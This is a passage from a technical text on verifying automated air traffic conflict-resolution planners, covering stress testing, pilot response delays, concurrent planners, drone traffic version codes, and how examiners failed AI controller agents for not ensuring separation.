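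Ten simultaneous losses of separation are much harder to deal with than one, especially in a cluster, where the aircraft need the same free space. A fallback such as sending two aircraft to unoccupied levels may work for the first pair and leave none for the others. A controller who takes over also has to instruct the aircraft one at a time.

For this reason, each rollout should use one consistent wind error across the sector. If the program draws a separate wind error for each aircraft, it exaggerates the risk between neighbours flying the same way and almost never simulates several crossings failing together. The same applies to other shared errors, such as a performance model that is wrong for every Boeing 737-800. The wind error can vary with place and height, as long as nearby aircraft have similar errors.

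### Searching for the likeliest failure

Most runs in random sampling simulate ordinary futures. Adaptive stress testing instead uses reinforcement learning to search for the most probable failure. The search varies disturbances such as gusts and pilots' manoeuvres, while the planner or other system under test stays fixed.

The method of Lee and colleagues scores each simulated future in its search. At every step, it adds the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance, so unlikely disturbances lower the score more. If the run ends without a failure, it also subtracts the smallest distance between the aircraft. The highest-scoring future therefore tends to be one that ends in a failure through the most likely disturbances. The search can work by choosing only the seeds for the simulator's random numbers, without access to the system's internal workings.

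Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The encounters began with aircraft likely to come close, and the researchers then searched for the worst outcome, so these percentages are not accident rates.

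Some failures involved a coincidence of timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and flew towards the other. In several three-aircraft encounters, the fault was in the logic of ACAS X, which coordinated aircraft in pairs. All three aircraft received contradictory messages, then climbed at identical rates and closed on one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this rare problem and were working on it.

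The method can also compare two systems. In 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 simulated futures in which ACAS X had a near collision and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. When the researchers searched for futures in which only TCAS had a near collision, they found 39. Developers could compare two versions of a planner this way to find out whether an update that improves the average result has introduced new failures.

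Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, applied the method to a trajectory predictor under development for airliners' onboard computers. They looked for turns whose reported length did not match their geometry, on simulated routes from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Each method had 5,000 attempts:

| Method | Failures found |
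|---|---|
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 |
| Random sampling | 5 |
| Cross-entropy method, which shifts sampling towards failures | 24 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 |

The last figure, 88 per cent, is not the predictor's failure rate, because once the search had found a failure, it produced many variations of it to find the most probable. Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. In another case, two waypoints were only 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued about 3 NM beyond its proper end. The routes from the database did not reveal this error, and an error of that size could hide a loss of separation in a forward check.

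A planner's developers could let the search choose the wind, climb rates and response times, and look for the most likely combination in which an accepted plan loses separation. For the climb past B, the search would add little, because ordinary sampling would find a failure within a few dozen runs. It would be more useful for a plan that fails once in 100,000 futures. If the search finds nothing, the 3/N rule does not apply, because the search's runs are not independent samples. Lee and colleagues say it then remains uncertain whether no failure exists or the search missed one.

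## What can change between the check and the manoeuvre

A forward check tests a clearance against the positions and plans that the computer had when the rollout began. Before the aircraft responds, another controller or planner may change one of those plans. The pilot may also act sooner or later than the rollout assumed. In either case, the clearance can lead to a loss of separation even though the check was correct for the information it used.

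### How far the traffic moves before the aircraft turns

Suppose a plan turns aircraft A by 30 degrees to avoid B, which is flying towards it. Both fly at 8 NM a minute, so they close at 16 NM a minute. A controller has to approve the turn and read it to the pilot by radio. In the table, the times for the controller and the pilot are illustrative, and the others follow from the six-second radar interval, BluebirdDT's speed and a bank angle of 25 degrees.

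| Stage | Time | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the radar position, at most | 6 s | 1.6 NM |
| Computation of one ten-minute rollout | 12 s | 3.2 NM |
| Controller's review | 15 s | 4.0 NM |
| Transmission and readback | 10 s | 2.7 NM |
| Pilot sets the new heading | 10 s | 2.7 NM |
| Aircraft turns through 30 degrees | 28 s | 7.5 NM |
| Total | 81 s | About 22 NM |

If the aircraft start 80 NM apart, they have plenty of room, but if they start 30 NM apart, they are only about 8 NM apart when A finishes its turn.

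A known delay does little harm, because the rollout can include it. Here the simulated turn should begin 53 seconds after the radar measurement. If the program turned A at once, it would test a path with the turn 7 NM too early. The delay also varies from one pilot to the next, which is harder to handle. A sampled check can vary the response time between rollouts, but a planner that runs only one rollout has to pick one value. A clearance triggered by the aircraft's positions depends less on exact timing.

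### Cone's study of early and late manoeuvres

*Effect of Conflict Resolution Maneuver Execution Delay on Losses of Separation* (Cone, 2010) measured how often a resolution that passed the check fails because the pilot starts it early or late. The resolutions went to the aircraft by data link, which sends clearances as digital messages instead of speech. In an earlier study by Mueller and Lozito, pilots typically started a turn 56 seconds after the message was sent and a level change 39 seconds after.

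Cone simulated a full day of busy traffic from April 2007 in the Cleveland centre's airspace. The Autoresolver generated resolutions and checked them with these typical delays. Cone then retested every resolution that passed, not just the one the program would have issued, with different starting times. For turns, the starting times ranged from 35 seconds early to 50 seconds late, which covers about 95 per cent of the response times that Mueller and Lozito observed.

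The main results concern 2,068 path stretches, or two-leg detours:

| Start of the turn | Original conflict returned | Secondary conflict appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds early | 79 (3.8%) | 38 (1.8%) |
| 20 seconds early | 43 (2.1%) | 26 (1.3%) |
| 20 seconds late | 89 (4.3%) | 17 (0.8%) |
| 50 seconds late | 182 (8.8%) | 45 (2.2%) |

The original conflict returned for at least one of the four starting times in 252 cases (12 per cent), and a secondary conflict appeared in 83 (4 per cent). Cone deliberately tested the edges of the range, and most pilots respond closer to the typical time, so the 12 per cent is not a failure rate for ordinary flights.

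Sharper turns were more sensitive to timing. The chance that the original conflict would return rose from about 5 per cent for a 15-degree turn to about 25 per cent for a 45-degree turn. Much of this is because the pilot flies to a fixed waypoint, so a late start changes the length of the path as well as its shape. For example, if an aircraft starts a detour 50 seconds late, and the detour was meant to delay it by one minute over 80 NM, it flies 1.1 NM further than planned with a 30-degree turn and 2.6 NM further with a 45-degree turn. With the 45-degree turn, it reaches the waypoint about 20 seconds behind schedule.

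The risk rose sharply when three minutes or less remained before the loss of separation. With three minutes left, a typical response leaves 124 seconds for the manoeuvre, but one that comes 50 seconds later leaves 74. With eight minutes left, the same delay reduces the available time by only about an eighth.

Cone also required the resolutions to keep aircraft an extra 0.5 or 1.5 NM apart. With more than three minutes left, the extra spacing at least halved the rate of returning conflicts. With less than three minutes left, it had little effect. Even an extra 1.5 NM did not eliminate returning conflicts, and Cone estimates that a rate near zero would take more than 9 NM of total separation, which would add considerable delay. Cone therefore recommends against closed detours of this kind as a first choice in the last three minutes. A level change, a voice instruction or an immediate turn would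 be better.

Secondary conflicts, which depend on where the other aircraft happen to be, were rarer but harder to remove. They occurred in every set of runs, however much time remained, and extra spacing barely changed their rate.

Level changes failed for a different reason. Cone tested 534 temporary changes, in which the aircraft could leave its original level and return to it up to 20 seconds early or late. The original conflict came back in 96 cases (18 per cent), mostly because the aircraft returned too soon. The Autoresolver had allowed for the pilot's delay in the first manoeuvre but not in the second. A planner that sends one resolution as two messages needs to allow for delay in responding to each. The experiment did not vary climb rates, and doing so would probably have caused more failures.

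For aircraft merging at the same arrival fix, the main danger was turning early, because it shortens the detour and so delays the aircraft too little. Among resolutions that kept aircraft 5 to 6 NM apart, an extra 0.5 NM of spacing cut the rate of returning conflicts from 70 per cent to under 10 per cent.

One remedy is to tell the pilot exactly where to begin. But pilots then need about two minutes to prepare, twice the usual time, which leaves less room for the manoeuvre. Cone also suggests checking a range of starting times before issuing the clearance, as the study did. This takes more computing, but it also covers secondary conflicts and makes aircraft fly longer detours only where timing matters.

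### When two planners decide at the same time

Other aircraft can also change course while a planner is checking a plan. Suppose aircraft A is flying west at 36,000 feet and aircraft B is flying south at 34,000 feet. Their routes cross, and both will reach the crossing at 12:06. One planner controls A and another controls B.

1. At 12:00:00, both planners copy the current plans of all aircraft.
2. A's planner tests a descent to 35,000 feet to avoid a third aircraft. In its copy B stays at 34,000, so the descent passes.
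3. B's planner tests a climb to 35,000 feet to avoid a fourth aircraft. In its copy A stays at 36,000, so the climb passes.
4. At 12:00:15, both planners issue their clearances. A and B will now reach the crossing at the same level and the same time.

More rollouts would not help, because each would use the other aircraft's old plan. A new check at 12:01 would find the conflict about four and a half minutes before the loss of separation. If the crossing had been only two minutes away at the start, the pilots might still have been responding to the first clearances when they needed new ones.

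Allowing only one planner or controller to instruct each aircraft prevents contradictory clearances to the same pilot. It does not prevent this conflict, because A and B each took instructions from only one source. A priority rule determines which aircraft must move once somebody notices the conflict, but B's planner still has to find out that A's plan has changed.

Locking prevents the conflict from arising. Before testing the descent, A's planner reserves 35,000 feet around the crossing, and B's planner has to wait or plan around the reservation. But a slow planner delays the others. With a 12-second rollout and a 15-second review, a lock would last almost half a minute. The lock also needs an expiry time in case the program holding it fails, and a planner whose lock has expired must not issue the clearance.

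### Version tokens in drone traffic management

Drone traffic management lets planners work at the same time and catches outdated checks at the end. Several companies, called service suppliers, may plan flights in the same airspace. The *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), from the international standards body ASTM, describes how they exchange plans. Each flight has one managing supplier. Its plan is a set of blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time, and carries a code, called an opaque version number, that changes whenever the plan does.

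To add or change a plan, a supplier follows these steps:

1. It asks a shared discovery service which other flights are nearby.
2. It obtains their plans and current codes from the suppliers that manage them.
3. It tests whether the new plan overlaps any of them in both space and time.
4. It submits the new plan to the discovery service, together with the codes of the plans it obtained.
5. The discovery service compares these with the latest codes. If one is missing or out of date, it refuses the plan, and the supplier has to fetch the new information and test again.

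In the example with A and B, suppose A's planner submits first. The service accepts the descent and gives A's plan a new code. B's planner then submits the climb with A's old code, so the service rejects the climb. B's planner tests the climb against A's new level, finds the conflict and looks for another solution.

InterUSS, an open-source project that tests this kind of software, included a similar case in a published test. The test program submitted a plan that overlapped an existing one, without including the existing plan's code. The service rejected the new plan and identified the one it conflicted with.

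A current code proves that the supplier had the latest plan, but not that the supplier tested it correctly or that the drone will follow it. As an exception, the supplier of a drone that has already left its planned airspace must report where the drone may go, even if that area overlaps other plans. The standard covers only planning conflicts between participating drones, not tactical ones, so using the same codes for en-route clearances would require a faster system and new evidence.

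ASTM estimates that planning flights apart in this way makes mid-air collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate depends mainly on how many operators take part and how often drones depart from their plans. It covers the whole planning process, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit comes from the codes.

The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) describes trials of the standard with six suppliers at test sites in New York, Virginia and Texas. Operators usually got a plan accepted on the first attempt, helped by displays of the other flights. Changing a plan took longer. When a higher-priority flight forced a drone to replan, replanning took an average of 74 seconds in New York and 162 seconds at the other sites, where there were only seven such cases and some operators had to land first. The FAA warns that problems with data collection and the human part of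 planning make these times a poor guide to a mature system. Even so, two airliners flying head-on would close by about 20 NM in 74 seconds.

When demand is heavy, other plans can change during a check and delay it. Jessen (2025), in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, simulated two suppliers that had to replan 40 flights because of a new airspace restriction. Whenever another plan changed during a check, the supplier had to start again, up to five times. When the 40 requests arrived within 30 seconds, the slowest 5 per cent of checks took nearly 30 seconds or longer. In the scenario, a drone already in flight had 60 seconds to get a new plan accepted before declaring an emergency procedure. The check could use about half of that time, leaving the rest for finding a route and sending it to the drone.

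The first valid submission wins, so the system favours fast connections over urgent flights. In Jessen's baseline runs, the service always rejected one particular flight. The service accepted that flight more often as Jessen slowed the rival supplier's connection. For aircraft separation, a planner with two minutes left to act should not have to compete with one looking for a shorter route. Jessen proposes adding priorities or some form of locking for urgent changes. ASTM is revising the standard, and the description of the revision lists priority, pre-emption and negotiation among its topics.

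### Traffic shared between controllers and computers

A controller and a planner can make the same mistake as two planners. De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examine an arrangement in which a computer directs some of the flights in a sector and a controller directs the rest. The controller remains responsible for all of them and can take back any flight from the computer. A conflict is mixed when the computer directs one of the flights and the controller directs the other.

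There are three ways to resolve a mixed conflict, in which the computer manages one flight and the controller manages the other. The controller can resolve it manually or hand the second flight to the computer as well. The computer can propose a solution, which takes effect if the controller accepts it or doesn't reject it in time. Or the computer can resolve the conflict alone by moving only its own flight. This last option requires the least work from the controller, but it may involve a longer detour than moving the other aircraft or both.

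The controller's knowledge can also be out of date. In an earlier simulator experiment by the same group, six controllers seemed to pay less attention to flights they had handed over. A controller who remembers such a flight at its old level may clear another aircraft into its path. De Rooij and colleagues suggest adding mixed conflicts to an on-screen list to warn the controller early, and briefly highlighting any change the computer makes. Software at the Maastricht centre, which controls high-level traffic over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, already highlights clearances sent by a controller's colleague.

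These proposals rest on a qualitative analysis. The researchers watched two Maastricht controllers for two hours each and drew on earlier studies, but had not yet measured how much longer a mixed conflict takes to resolve. Other Delft researchers have tried to reduce the number of such conflicts. *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control* describes a program that divides flights between the controller and the automation, taking into account expected interactions between the two groups. The program consistently gave the controller the more complex flights while balancing the workload, but only two controllers took part in the live simulation.

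### Conflicts across a sector boundary

Neighbouring sectors have separate controllers and may in future have separate planners. Suppose A is due to be handed over to the next sector at an agreed 34,000 feet, and that sector's controller has cleared B on that basis to cross A's route at 35,000, just beyond the boundary. If the first sector's planner now keeps A at 35,000 to avoid local traffic, its check may find no conflict up to the boundary, even though A will conflict with B just after crossing it.

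Today, standing agreements between sectors and a controller who coordinates with the neighbours make such conflicts less likely. The next sector can plan around an agreed handover level, so a planner should get that sector's consent before changing the level rather than inform it afterwards. The Delft thesis *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* concludes that automation should work under the same agreements as controllers and be able to issue the same instructions.

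### Checking again before issue

A planner can repeat the check with the latest positions and plans just before it sends the clearance. In the first example, the information behind the check may be 33 seconds old by the time the controller finishes the review. Repeating the full rollout would take another 12 seconds, but testing only A's new path would be much faster.

If another planner issues a clearance between the second check and the transmission, the two clearances can still conflict. Version codes prevent this if one service compares the codes and records the new plan in a single step, and if every planner waits for that service to accept its plan before sending anything to a pilot.

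A check made before an instruction is issued cannot cover what happens afterwards. In the example, another 48 seconds pass between the start of the transmission and the end of the turn. During that time, other planners could treat both A's old path and its new one as occupied. For a level change, no other aircraft would get A's old level until A had left it. This uses more airspace, which may be hard to spare in a cluster.

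### Monitoring whether the aircraft complies

After a clearance is issued, conformance monitoring checks whether the aircraft follows it. At Maastricht, the display warns the controller if a pilot selects the wrong level, fails to climb or descend as instructed, or leaves the cleared route. A separate alert appears when the software predicts a loss of separation within six minutes. A final alert, based only on radar, appears two minutes before the predicted loss.

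Drone suppliers monitor position reports, and the ASTM standard also treats a long gap in them as a departure from the plan. The managing supplier then marks the airspace where the drone might go and notifies the suppliers of nearby flights. If the drone does not return to an agreed plan within a time limit, it must end its flight under the emergency procedure.

A monitor cannot immediately tell a slow pilot from one who has missed the message. With Cone's response times, an alarm set for 56 seconds after a data-link message would go off for many pilots who were about to turn. Waiting 106 seconds, the late end of the range, would avoid most of those false alarms, but two head-on aircraft would come 28 NM closer in that time. An acknowledgement from the pilot, or a report of the heading selected in the cockpit, can reveal a problem sooner than the aircraft's position does.

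### Why constant replanning can be unstable

When monitoring reveals a problem, the planner has to make a new plan, which can start the same race again. Suppose the planners for A and B both detect at 12:01 that their aircraft will meet at 35,000 feet. Each tests a descent to 34,000 feet against the other aircraft's current plan, and both descents pass. The aircraft now conflict at 34,000 feet. A priority rule prevents this if it requires B's planner to act and A's to keep its plan.

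*Comparing the Performance of Traffic Coordination Methods for Advanced Aerial Mobility* (Romani de Oliveira, Pinto Neto and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar loop in simulations of four drones at the same height. Each drone avoided the others independently, then turned back towards its destination. Sometimes the turn back recreated the conflict, and the drones repeated the sequence until the simulation ended after 1,000 seconds. In one example where the loop did end, a drone took 672 seconds to arrive. Under a central plan for the same four flights, every drone arrived within 447 seconds.

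In another method tested in the same study, drones reserve the next cell of airspace and follow a fixed order of priority. This produced no endless loops and no breaches of the required distance in 373,680 scenarios, even though an unexpected drone entered each one. But that drone cooperated and waited outside if its first cell was occupied, which an airliner usually cannot do.

A single planner can also be unstable. If the predicted distance between two aircraft alternates between 4.9 and 5.1 NM with successive radar updates, a planner that reacts each time will issue a turn, cancel it and issue it again. It could instead issue the turn when the predicted distance falls below 5 NM and cancel the turn only when the aircraft would pass at least 7 NM apart without it.

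The pilot's response time also limits how often new clearances are useful. If a planner sends a new turn every 30 seconds and the crew needs 56 seconds to begin one, each instruction is out of date before the aircraft follows it. Mallard is meant to replan every few seconds, but this need not cause the same problem if it keeps the clearances it has issued until a new check finds a conflict. According to de Rooij and colleagues, controllers often wait before acting on a distant conflict because it may disappear without any action. Under heavy workload, they tend to act at once so that they don't have to keep watching it.

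## Separation kept and separation ensured: how examiners judged AI controllers

A forward check can also fail because it tests a weaker standard than the one controllers learn. It shows whether aircraft stay apart if every planned instruction arrives. Controllers learn ensured separation, which means that aircraft stay apart even if no further instruction reaches them. In 2025, British examiners failed two AI controllers on safety, although the examiners' published comments record no loss of separation.

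### A turn that nobody has issued yet

Suppose aircraft A is flying east at 34,000 feet and aircraft B is flying north at 35,000 feet. Both fly at 8 NM a minute and are 64 NM from where their routes cross, so they will reach that point in 8 minutes. A has to leave the sector at 35,000 feet. The planner proposes clearing A to climb now and turning B 20 degrees left four minutes later, so that B passes behind A.

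In the rollout, A and B pass 7.9 NM apart, or 5.9 NM apart if B turns a minute late. A hundred rollouts with delays of up to a minute would all show no loss of separation, because each includes the turn. If B never turns, the two aircraft lose separation about seven and a half minutes after the climb clearance and then meet at the crossing.

A controller could instead leave A at 34,000 feet until it is safely past B, or turn B first and clear A to climb once B is on its new heading. If B turns first, 10 degrees is enough to give the same 7.9 NM. With either plan, the two aircraft stay separated no matter when the radio fails.

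Large-scale radio failures do happen. On 4 January 2026, controllers in Greece lost contact with most of the aircraft they were handling (Reuters, *Greek airspace blackout linked to old systems, not cyberattack, report says*, 2026). The outage lasted eight hours, and the authorities had to clear the airspace. Investigators rated the danger to flights as low, but Reuters does not give their reasons, so the case is not evidence that ensured separation kept the aircraft apart. A single instruction can also go missing for ordinary reasons, such as the planner crashing or the controller being busy with another flight.

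### The trainee exam adapted for machines

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, built BluebirdDT. Carvell and colleagues describe how the project turned NATS's first course for trainee controllers into Machine Basic Training, an exam for programs.

The human course lasts five months. Trainees study subjects such as law, weather and aircraft performance, and work through about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, with a person playing the pilots. British regulations determine what the course must teach. In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the researchers decided which of the practical objectives a program should meet. They kept four of the six competencies:

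- Safety: keeping aircraft separated and ensuring that they stay so.
- Controlling: giving effective and timely instructions.
- Planning: anticipating conflicts and future traffic.
- Coordination: delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed.

They left out communication and human factors, so the programs send commands through a software interface and do not have to speak to anyone.

Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but the exam exercises stay hidden. In the exam, the program controls three 30-minute simulations. An instructor watches each run, grades every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, and writes down the reasons. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory, without a fixed pass mark. Small, isolated errors rarely cause a program to fail, but a single safety error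 often lowers the safety grade severely. To pass, a program needs a satisfactory mark in every competency.

The exam works only if BluebirdDT reproduces the conflicts that the instructors designed. To test this, the researchers replayed clearances from 46 trainee runs on the college's simulator in the twin. Average errors were about 0.2 NM horizontally and between 10 and 37 feet vertically. In each exercise, fewer than 8 per cent of aircraft exceeded the instructors' limits of 2.5 NM and 500 feet. But this test compares one simulator with another. The twin is much less accurate when compared with real descents, so aircraft in the exam are probably more predictable than real ones.

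### How closely the instructors agreed

To test whether the grades depended on which instructor gave them, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 recorded half-hour scenarios, some handled by trainees and others by AI agents.

The average Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means two instructors ranked the runs in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. This adds almost no new evidence, since a W of 0.64 among seven instructors implies an average Spearman correlation of about 0.58.

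Randomly shuffling the scores clearly lowered the correlations, so the agreement was not due to chance. The instructors were about as consistent on agents as on trainees. With a correlation of 0.59, however, two instructors could still disagree about a particular run. The researchers do not give a separate figure for safety, the competency that both agents failed.

### Hawk, Falcon and their results

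Hawk is a rule-based agent. Its developers built its decision tree from training materials, interviews with experts and discussions with instructors. One set of rules resolves conflicts, and another shortens routes and reduces the time aircraft spend below their cruising level.

Falcon is an optimisation-based agent that represents each aircraft's plan as a series of waypoints and levels. An evolutionary algorithm tries many random variations of these plans and concentrates on the ones that score best for safety, exit conditions and efficiency.

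Both agents took the exam in January 2025, and a revised version of Hawk took it again in August. The table gives the assessor's final marks.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
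| Hawk, August | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon did well on coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. It scored lower than Hawk on controlling, since it tended to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable techniques the college teaches.

In January, three of Hawk's aircraft missed their exit levels, one by enough to affect two other sectors. The assessor noted that Hawk had not tried to make that aircraft circle to lose height. The developers then gave exit levels a higher priority and changed Hawk's rules to identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left at its agreed level.

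Safety did not improve enough to pass. The assessor recorded no losses of separation for Falcon in any exercise, but noted "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". Hawk also maintained separation throughout, according to the comment on it, but the comment listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. Carvell and colleagues do not say which round this comment comes from, but Hawk failed on safety in both. Six failures in three half-hour runs is an average of one every 15 minutes, and none of them would appear in a count of losses of separation.

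The unsafe clearance had "retrospective headings applied", which suggests that Hawk gave the clearance first and only then issued the turns that made it safe. But in August the assessor also praised Hawk, under planning, for using safe initial levels until it had confirmed that further levels were safe. Hawk apparently did not do this consistently enough to pass on safety.

### The agent with a shortened planning horizon

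The agent whose planning horizon NATS cut so that it could run in real time failed the exam for a different reason. In the interview published by CANSO, Richard Cannon attributes the failure to occasional trouble with long-term planning and teamwork, but he does not name the agent.

Cannon says analytical results suggest the underlying cause was a shortage of processing power, but gives no figures. The team planned to speed up the code and have the agent retake the exam. A more direct test would be to slow the simulation, restore the full horizon and ask instructors to grade the same exercises. If the agent still planned badly, its method would be at fault.

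More computing power would not necessarily help an agent ensure separation. In the example with A and B, the original plan passes whether the rollout lasts ten minutes or an hour, because both rollouts include B's turn.

### Withholding the later instructions

A program can test for ensured separation by leaving out of the rollout all instructions after a chosen clearance. Each simulated aircraft then carries out only the instructions it already has. If two aircraft lose separation, the plan depends on a later message that might not arrive. Mallard's loss-of-communication test uses this principle, with 15 minutes of silence.

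The simulated radio failure has to begin at the right moment. In a plan with six clearances, the radio could fail at seven points, before the first clearance or after any of the six. At BluebirdDT's usual speed, a 15-minute rollout takes 18 seconds, so testing all seven points one after another takes about two minutes. The rollouts are independent, so a computer with enough processor cores could run them at the same time.

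This still assumes that messages arrive in order until the radio fails completely. In practice, one pilot may miss a message while another hears the next. The table shows the possible outcomes for two ways of getting A to 35,000 feet.

| Messages that take effect | Climb A, then turn B | Turn B, then climb A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Safe, 1,000 feet apart | Safe, 1,000 feet apart |
| First only | Loss of separation | Safe, 1,000 feet apart |
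| Second only | Safe, 1,000 feet apart | Loss of separation |
| Both | Safe, 7.9 NM apart | Safe, 7.9 NM apart |

The plan that turns B first keeps the aircraft separated if the radio fails completely at any point, but not if only the first message is lost. Six clearances give 64 combinations of received and missed messages, and each further clearance doubles that number.

The planner can avoid most of this work by testing each clearance separately, just before issuing it. It simulates the latest traffic with that clearance and no other new instructions. If B has missed its turn, the rollout shows B still flying towards the crossing, and the planner rejects A's climb. This takes one rollout per clearance, however long the plan is. The planner still needs to test the whole plan beforehand, because a series of safe steps can leave no safe next step.

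Testing each clearance separately would also catch a problem that the exam simulator can hide. BluebirdDT lets an agent send several clearances at once, while a controller on the radio has to give them one after another. If a program tests A's climb and B's turn together, it will not detect that the climb is safe only after B has turned.

### What the test leaves to judgement

Some conflicts exist before the planner acts. Two aircraft may enter the sector at the same level on crossing routes, and a silent rollout will show a loss of separation whatever the planner does with other flights. A sensible rule would be to reject a clearance only if it adds a loss of separation or brings one forward. But this rule does not limit how long the planner may leave the original conflict unresolved. Acting ten minutes ahead may waste fuel on a conflict that would have disappeared, while waiting until two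 minutes ahead leaves little time to repeat a lost message.

The result of the check also depends on the length of the silence. With five minutes, the check would pass the unsafe climb in the example, because A and B lose separation only after seven and a half. With fifteen, it would catch the climb but also reject some clearances that a controller would have ample time to correct.

Headings cause a further difficulty because they have no end point. Kent and colleagues warn that an aircraft on a heading may leave the sector or meet other traffic if communication fails. B's 10-degree turn keeps it clear of A, but after 15 minutes on that heading B is 21 NM from its route, so a strict test could reject the turn that a controller would use. The result also depends on whether pilots hold their last heading after a radio failure or return to their route.

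Carvell and colleagues also expect a plan to be safe whatever the weather or the pilot's response time. Keeping A at 34,000 feet nearly meets this standard, because the vertical gap does not depend on the wind or on when B reaches the crossing. Sideways separation is less certain. If two aircraft pass 5.1 NM apart in a silent rollout, they have not lost separation, but an examiner could reasonably say that nobody ensured it. Developers would have to choose a margin and sample the uncertainties within the silent rollouts.

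A strict standard can also leave a planner with no acceptable plan. In a cluster of conflicting aircraft, every available plan may depend on a second instruction. If the planner rejects them all, the aircraft remain in conflict, so it needs a rule for choosing the plan that depends least on further instructions, or for calling a controller early enough to help.

Developers could check how well such a test matches expert opinion by running it on the recorded clearances from all 19 scenarios in the agreement study and comparing the results with the instructors' safety grades. Carvell and colleagues plan to go further by developing numerical measures of good control, designing agents that pursue them, and asking experts to judge the resulting behaviour. The experts' judgements could reveal a measure that an agent can satisfy while still controlling badly.

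### How much the exam results prove

Examiners based each mark on three half-hour runs. If these were a random sample of traffic, an agent that lost separation in 63 per cent of such runs would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing all three without a loss. The absence of losses is therefore very weak evidence that either agent is safe. The failures to ensure separation are more informative, because they occurred often enough to appear in such a small sample.

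Hawk's improvement is evidence that instructors' feedback helps developers, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers appear to have used the same three exercises in both rounds. If so, the developers learned from the January reports about mistakes in exercises that Hawk would face again, and some of their changes may not help in other traffic. The examiners also knew they were grading a program. The agreement study shows that they agreed with one another when grading agents, but they could all have been too strict or too lenient.

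The exam covers the first stage of a controller's training and uses a fictional sector with prearranged exit agreements, so even a full pass would be far from enough to qualify for a licence. Carvell and colleagues do not report how many trainees pass the same exercises, which makes it hard to compare the agents with beginners.

Karp and Iannotta describe an earlier trial with recorded London traffic, in which an agent controlled flights between 20,000 and 30,000 feet. Human controllers handled the layer above and then commented on the agent's performance. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but the article gives no grades or safety figures. Keane and colleagues report that the twin can also simulate one real sector for a given day while replaying the recorded traffic around it. Examiners could therefore grade agents on much more varied traffic than the three Medway exercises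 provide.

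## Independent safeguards and the safety case

A second safeguard adds much protection only if it fails for different reasons from the first. Agent Mallard's plan search, its forward check and the exam it will eventually take all run in BluebirdDT, so a plan that depends on one wrong climb rate can pass all three.

### What a planner and its check can share

The simulator is the most obvious part that the planner and the safety check share. If the planner tests every plan in the simulator and proposes only those that pass, 100 per cent of its proposals will pass a second run of the same simulation unless the traffic has changed.

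Separate simulators can still share errors if they use the same data or code. If a controller does not enter a clearance, every program that reads the clearance record will have incorrect information about that aircraft. If the planner and the check use the same function to convert radar positions into map coordinates, a mistake in that function will misplace the aircraft in both. Having a different team write the check helps, but both teams can make the same mistake if they work from the same faulty specification.

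### How one shared cause dominates

A fault tree traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it. If the event requires several independent failures to happen together, its probability is the product of their probabilities. When any one of the failures is enough, the probability of the event is roughly the sum, as long as the individual probabilities are small.

Take two safeguards that each miss one dangerous conflict in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same conflict once in a million cases. Now suppose that one in ten of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that defeats both:

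```
Both safeguards miss the conflict: about 0.0001008
  EITHER a shared cause defeats both: 0.0001
  OR both fail separately: 0.0009 x 0.0009 = 0.00000081
```

The combined failure rate is about 100 times higher than the independent calculation suggests, and the shared cause accounts for more than 99 per cent of it. Improving the safeguards helps only if the improvement reaches that cause:

| Design | Both or all safeguards fail |
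|---|---|
| Two safeguards, no shared cause | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two safeguards, one failure in ten shared | About 1 in 10,000 |
| The same, with separate failures ten times rarer | About 1 in 10,000 |
| The same, plus a third safeguard with the same shared cause | About 1 in 10,000 |
| The same, plus a third that the shared cause cannot affect and that misses 1 in 100 | About 1 in 1,000,000 |

In the last row, a fairly poor safeguard helps more than a tenfold improvement to two good ones. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, and the true share is hard to measure because joint failures are rare. Developers therefore have to argue for independence largely from the design, by listing what each safeguard reads, what it runs on and who wrote it.

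### TSAFE and the last two minutes

NASA's Advanced Airspace Concept, a design for automated separation, includes a second program, TSAFE, that backs up the Autoresolver. Erzberger and Heere's *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts* divides the work between them by time. The Autoresolver handles conflicts from about 30 to 2 minutes before loss of separation. TSAFE handles those that appear later or that the Autoresolver could not resolve. The last layer is TCAS, the collision avoidance system on board large airliners, which acts about 20 to 35 seconds before a predicted collision.

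TSAFE calculates its turns differently from the Autoresolver, whose first sketch treats a turn as an instant change of heading. Correcting the sketch afterwards works well with more than two minutes left. Closer in, the turn itself takes up much of the remaining time. Its radius is:

R = V² / (g tan φ)

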